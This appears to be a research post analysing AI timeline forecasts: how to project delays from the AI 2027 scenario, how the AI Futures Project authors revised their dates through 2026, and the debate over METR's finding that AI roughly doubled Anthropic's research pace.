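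The reply's answer to the nanosecond example matters more for projecting a delay. The reply argues that the difficulty of each doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a forecaster who starts from a shorter horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which makes the whole curve later. Suppose AI turns out to have a horizon of 7.5 minutes instead of 15. If the forecaster changes only the horizon, a one-year horizon comes about a month later. If the forecaster also lengthens the first doubling time, the missing doubling takes five months (4.5 / 0.9), and everything after it comes five months later. On this view, if the horizon is behind only because it started lower, the forecaster should add the lag once to each later date.

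titotal also found an outright error. The model had to estimate how much AI would speed up research at stages between the present, when the multiplier was about 1.1, and the superhuman coder, when Lifland expected 8.5. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. The published code exaggerated AI's help in the middle years, and when run backwards it implied that AI had once made research slower than having no AI at all.

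Correcting that error made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of AI Futures Project's own, moved the median in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project argued that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone" and called the change substantial but normal for a young field.

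titotal was right that the data could not choose between the curves, and the size of the correction supports the warning that the original results looked more precise than they were. But the same lack of data counts against a confident exponential forecast. Someone who accepts the critique should widen the range of dates in both directions, and should be wary of using a few months' lag in the time horizon to choose a new one.

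### Extrapolating uplift

Extrapolating uplift avoids the question of what time horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo prefers this method, and in August 2026 he and his colleagues used a simple version in which the extra speed that AI gives programmers, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. With a present uplift U₀, a required uplift U₁ and a doubling time τ,

months remaining = τ × log₂ ((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

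Kokotajlo started from his estimate of a twofold uplift. He assumed that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
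|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The uplift estimates of 4 and 1.04 come from the staff survey and the METR study, respectively, and lead to dates for the automated coder that are two and a half years apart. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys imply about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the company's trend, and then to five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

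In this extrapolation, overestimating the present uplift from AI delays every later milestone by the same amount. If the extra speed is half what Kokotajlo thinks, AI needs one more doubling, which adds five months to each date. Underestimating the doubling time instead lengthens the whole wait in proportion. The first error can be corrected by adding a fixed lag to each later date, and the second by dividing the predicted wait by the actual pace as a fraction of the predicted pace.

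May 2028 is 37 months after publication. That date implies an overall pace of about 0.57 if the scenario's automated coder was due in January 2027, or 0.62 if it was due in March. Both are well below the 0.75 that the authors measured the same month. Both methods could be reasonable if progress slows from here, but a forecaster can't count them as independent confirmation of one date.

### When a delay grows, vanishes or reveals a wrong mechanism

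Some early delays don't affect later milestones. A company may release a strong model a few weeks after a deadline, or investors may revalue a company late and all at once, as happened with OpenAI. Neither event slows the work that leads to the next milestone, so even adding the lag to that milestone's date is too pessimistic, and the original date can stand.

A late start could also shorten the takeoff. If companies keep buying chips while they wait for some missing idea, they will have more computing power when they find it. At 2.6-fold growth a year, a one-year delay leaves them with 2.6 times as much. Kokotajlo has suggested that takeoff could then be extremely fast. Dividing by the pace gives the opposite result, because it stretches the takeoff along with everything before it.

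Results from the AI Futures Model also support division, though for a different reason. Of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have stronger feedback than the old takeoff model's median, compared with about 17% of all simulations. The same assumptions that make AI good at coding early also tend to make its research taste improve quickly. A missed date is therefore evidence for a slower takeoff, even if the delay doesn't cause one. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right.

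A delay shows that the mechanism is wrong when the predicted cause arrives without its effect. In the scenario, longer time horizons lead to faster coding, which leads to faster research. If AI could do month-long tasks in METR's tests but made real programmers only twice as fast, the later milestones might not follow even with more time. The forecaster would have to find out what the tests had missed before calculating a new date.

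The mechanism can also be wrong when nothing is late. Dividing 23 months by 1.04, the time horizon's pace against the April 2025 model, puts the superhuman coder in February 2027. But the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's median settings, put it in December 2031. The old model with comparable settings had given January 2027, and AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference:

| Change to the model | Added delay |
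|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |

Part of the largest change came from correcting an unnoticed assumption. In the old model, AI that doubled the speed of research would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever, as if good ideas never became harder to find. This mistake couldn't have been detected with a pace multiplier based on time horizons, because the mistake mostly affected predictions for years that hadn't happened yet.

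### Choosing a rule

How a forecaster carries a delay forward should depend on its cause, and the wrong rule can produce implausible dates. The scenario allows 23 months to reach the superhuman coder. Dividing that by 0.17, the February grade for research uplift, moves the milestone to July 2036. If that grade mostly reflects an overestimated starting level, it is better to add a lag, and even a full year's lag moves the milestone only to March 2028.

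The last column applies each rule to the example of a target that arrives in month 5 instead of month 4.

| Cause of the delay | Suitable rule | Takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| A late release or a one-off revaluation | Keep the original date | January 2027 |
| A lower starting level, or an interruption that has ended | Add the lag once | February 2027 |
| Every step takes longer in the same proportion | Divide by the pace | June 2027 |
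| Computing power or staff grow more slowly after 2026 | Refit the growth model | August 2027, at a later pace of 0.6 |
| AI helps research less than expected | Model the feedback | October 2027, with a speed-up of 1.2 |
| Abilities arrive without their expected effects | Rebuild the forecast | No date yet |

A delay can have several causes at once. If AI started from a lower level than assumed and chips also become scarce, a forecaster should correct the starting level first, then apply the slowdown only to the remaining work. Dividing the whole timeline by one average pace would treat the error in the starting level as a permanent loss of speed, and would leave out a slowdown that hasn't begun.

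## How the authors' dates moved as evidence came in

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have kept publishing new dates since AI 2027 came out, moving them later during 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. These revisions allow a partial test of projecting from early delays. In February and August 2026, the group measured how fast events were moving and projected dates from that pace. In November, much better evidence arrived about one of the quantities they had graded worst.

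The authors changed the milestones they were forecasting, so their dates don't form a single series. This table gives the median dates from the two authors who forecast throughout.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Automated coder (AC) | Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder (AC) | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
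| Automated coder (AC) | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

The size of some changes is hard to see because the rows cover different milestones. Kokotajlo's dates in the first two rows are less than two years apart, but the first is for AGI and the second is for an automated coder, which should arrive earlier. His expectations had therefore slipped by more than the difference between the two dates.

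A median also shows little about how sure a forecaster is. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029 and a range of January 2027 to January 2050. The three medians spanned more than two years, but the early ends of the ranges were within five months of each other. The forecasters mostly disagreed about how long AC might take if it didn't come soon.

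### Later dates in 2025

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to around 2030 by November 2025 because, he said, events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The larger change came in December with the release of the authors' AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than their April 2025 model had.

Most of the three-year shift to a later date came from new assumptions in the model, and little came from events that month. Anyone who saw only the two dates would have concluded that AI progress had fallen far short of expectations.

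The authors' own medians moved less than their models' dates. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, although the model's output was December 2028. He had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify, so his date already allowed for part of the model's error. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had added it. His median for AC at the start of 2026 was about two years later than his old date for the superhuman coder, which is a slightly harder milestone.

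### Reports of a postponed scenario

Marcus declared the scenario officially postponed in November 2025. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had slipped by two years, from 2028 to 2030, but newspapers counted three because they measured the delay from the year in the title, 2027, to the authors' new medians.

These reports also treated a changed forecast as a failed prediction. A median should move whenever the forecaster learns something, but the predictions in the 2027 chapters can fail only when their dates pass. In November 2025 the superhuman coder wasn't due for another 16 months. If a later median had postponed the scenario, then the scenario should have moved forward again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's date for AC became more than a year earlier.

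The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the change of direction in November 2026 under a headline about a former OpenAI researcher changing his tune. The phrase makes a revision sound like an admission of inconsistency, though Kokotajlo had said he would revise his dates in both directions.

### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

In April, Kokotajlo listed four main reasons for the earlier AC dates. The authors had switched to METR's revised time-horizon test and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need at 80% success from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

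A simplified calculation shows how much the last two could matter. It starts from a one-hour horizon and assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time.

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Months until AC |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | Three working years | 69 |
| 4 months | Three working years | 50 |
| 4 months | One working year | 44 |

The shorter doubling time saves 19 months, and the lower requirement saves another six. Kokotajlo's date moved by less than this total of 25 months because he expects doublings to get faster anyway.

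The revised doubling time only partly reflected new evidence about AI. New models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, but the revised test also showed a faster trend than the old one, and the authors had reanalysed older results. Opus 4.6 prompted them to lower the requirement, but this was a judgment, and someone equally impressed by the model could have left it at three years.

The August revision was smaller, and the authors described their dates as hardly changed. But they had redefined each date as when a milestone would arrive if AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of them had already been assuming this, so it's hard to tell how much the new definition moved the medians.

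The August model could estimate the date of AC from coding uplift or revenue as well as from the time horizon, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. The agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen the inputs. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of a simpler uplift model before choosing his inputs.

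Kokotajlo also considered the scenario's 75% grade, but moved his date by only one month in response. Although he was the person most committed to projecting from AI 2027, he gave that method little weight compared with more direct evidence about coding.

The same update reported early results from P-Zero Research, which was testing research taste. They suggested that the model Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland slightly raised his setting for how fast AI's taste improves, and Halstead took the results as a reason to expect AC sooner as well.

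### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

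METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval for its benchmark index because the interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one measure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is simpler but leaves out the long baseline period.

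The index included models that Anthropic had not released, which matters because someone looking only at public models could explain the data by a single jump when Mythos appeared (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). An earlier estimate, made before the index included the latest internal models, put progress at about 1.7 times the old pace, compared with 1.9 in METR's study.

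When METR added models from other companies, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's early scores may have understated the company's progress, in which case part of the acceleration is an artefact, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first explanation would weaken the finding much more than the second.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

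METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors. That is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders with the index, which was not the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders who accept the 80% are therefore mainly trusting METR's judgment.

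Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In the public version of its August risk report, the company estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

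The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two organisations' similar figures only weakly confirm each other, since both used Anthropic's data.

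### The reversal of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues announced in the title of an update that the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster, looked likely in 2027 after all. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

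In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland changed his mind even more. Less than three months earlier, his median for an automated coder (AC) had been January 2030. An SAR in 2027 implies an AC by then, since a company that no longer needed human researchers would presumably not need human programmers either.

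The authors based the new dates on their estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches in spring 2027. The next table repeats their calculation (1 plus AI's share of the extra speed) using METR's other figures for the pace and smaller shares for AI.

| Pace compared with the past | AI causes 80% of the extra speed | AI causes 50% | AI causes 30% |
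|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

In Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had been less than 4%. Someone who fully trusted that figure would need evidence at least 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it to reach even odds. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real speed-up and a 30% chance of reporting a false one would raise the 4% only to 10%. The authors' much stronger reaction makes sense if they trusted METR's reading of the hidden evidence more than their own model. They had some reason to, since they had often corrected the model.

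They then dated SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising uplift from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
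| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. They rely heavily on METR's estimate and on reports from Anthropic and its staff, so an error in those figures would move several dates at once. The last method is the least convincing. If a model can reproduce the present only through rare combinations of settings, there is little reason to trust its forecast for next February. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, made the model's dates later.

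The authors had not settled on an explanation for the model's failure, but their biggest change in December 2025 was to lower their estimate of how much AI helps research before it automates coding. METR's finding concerns that same help. If the finding is right, the 2025 scenario was closer to the truth on this point than the more careful model that replaced it. Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes, which had helped his forecast in 2025, moved his dates in the wrong direction this time.

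### How much faster researchers would have to work

A twofold pace implies a much larger speed-up for researchers, which Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report, works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from the premise that progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplied half of the old pace and only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, she used a range of two to three.

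Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the improvement, so an improvement of two to three times requires labour to speed up four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrived at roughly ten times by October. Anthropic's staff had reported about twelve times in informal Slack polls.

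Such a figure would have surprised most outside experts a few months earlier. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold acceleration very unlikely, and according to its full title, such a speedup would mean radically shorter timelines. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

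Tadepalli at first accepted METR's findings but later came to doubt the labour figures. He calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI. He suspects the researchers would reject that trade.

OpenAI had asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a labour speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster. The comparison excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full effect is larger, and OpenAI's researchers may gain less from AI than Anthropic's. But these two reasons don't comfortably explain the gap between 1.3 and 12. Asking people what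 they would give up also seems a better test than asking for a multiple in a chat poll.

OpenAI's figures on completed work support the same conclusion. Its November report estimated that its agents finished 46% of their research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If AI did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go 1.85 times as fast. This is only a rough upper limit, because partly finished tasks can also save time. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users, so people still had to do most of the work in some areas.

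### One company and one index

Tadepalli's main alternative explanation is faster growth in computing power for experiments, which METR had not ruled out. Using a model of Greenblatt's, he estimates that if this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if AI helped no more than before. Dividing METR's factor of 1.9 by 1.24 would leave about 1.5 to explain. He argues that Anthropic would have wanted to expand its experiments as AI made researchers more productive, because each researcher could then make better use of the chips.

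The argument is strong, but it doesn't fully separate the two causes. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI deserves some of the credit. A forecaster still needs to know how much each cause contributed, because a company can't keep doubling the growth of its chip supply.

LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the data quite well. By the authors' formula, that slope would mean an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.5. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and may be versions of the same systems, so the chart may have fewer independent points than it appears to.

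Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to companies' shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR's baseline already includes much of that acceleration, so reasoning models alone don't explain the rise after October 2025. Another technical advance could have contributed.

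If AI were already the main source of progress, a company with weaker internal models should be falling behind. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have caught up with the leaders' public models, although its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He accepts that the leaders' unreleased models may still be ahead, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

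In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Research also includes choosing which questions to ask and deciding whether an unclear result means anything. If AI is much weaker at these parts, progress on the index could keep accelerating without AI reaching SAR.

### From automated research to superintelligence

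We could estimate today's speed-up correctly and still not know what happens after AI takes over AI research. Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence has no bearing on this step. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often think AI will need data from outside AI research, and they could accept everything in METR's report without changing their minds.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between Tadepalli's and the AI Futures Project's. He updated strongly towards AI automating its own research soon and moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, this labour increases the total research effort, and this effort produces better AI.

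The METR report made Davidson much more confident in the first step but changed his view of the second only slightly. Progress had doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But a shortage of computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and nobody has tested that. On the third step, he thinks each unit of effort may be producing somewhat more progress than he had assumed. If AI didn't cause the acceleration, this increase in progress per unit of effort must have, unless extra staff or experiments explain it.

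Other forecasters also expected slower progress than the authors' new dates implied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who has long expected slower progress, gave an intelligence explosion roughly a 20% chance before 2029. Erdil's event is more demanding than SAR but has a year longer to happen, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they do show that people who had seen the same public report still disagreed widely.

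### Events, models and a failed projection

Only some of the revisions resulted from new events:

| Revision | New evidence about AI | Changes in method or definition |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's later AGI date, 2025 | Progress slower than in the scenario | Minor, as far as he explained it |
| Later dates in the December 2025 model | Little | Most of the three to five years |
| Earlier AC dates, April 2026 | New models on the fast trend | Revised METR test, new analysis, lower requirement for AC |
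| Slightly earlier AC dates, August 2026 | Rising uplift and revenue | Two new methods, no allowance for government slowdowns |
| SAR expected in 2027, November 2026 | METR's findings at Anthropic | New extrapolations after the model's failure |

The November evidence was new to the authors, but METR estimates that the acceleration had begun around October 2025, before they gave research uplift its very low grade in February. The pace was increasing as they measured it, and they were measuring mostly from outside the companies where this was happening.

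Projecting from the early delay gave a poor forecast of the AI-driven speed-up. By November 2026, 19 months after publication, reality should have reached the scenario's mid-April 2026 at 65% of its pace, or early June 2026 at 75%. Lifland and colleagues instead place the speed-up at about the scenario's April 2027, ten to twelve months later than those projections. The February grade for uplift alone, 0.17, would have put reality at the scenario's July 2025. The error is smaller if experiments or a one-time jump explain much of the acceleration, but that grade, the lowest, was still a poor guide to the following months.

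Projecting from the new lead also fails. Covering 24 months of the scenario in 19 months is a pace of 1.26. At that pace, the superhuman coder, due after 23 months in the scenario, should have arrived in early October 2026, but no company is known to have one. Either the estimated speed-up is too high, or AI can speed up research this much before it fully automates coding, contrary to the scenario's order. In both cases, the pace of the research speed-up can't be used to date the superhuman coder. The authors' November list of methods no longer includes dividing the scenario's timeline by the pace of progress.
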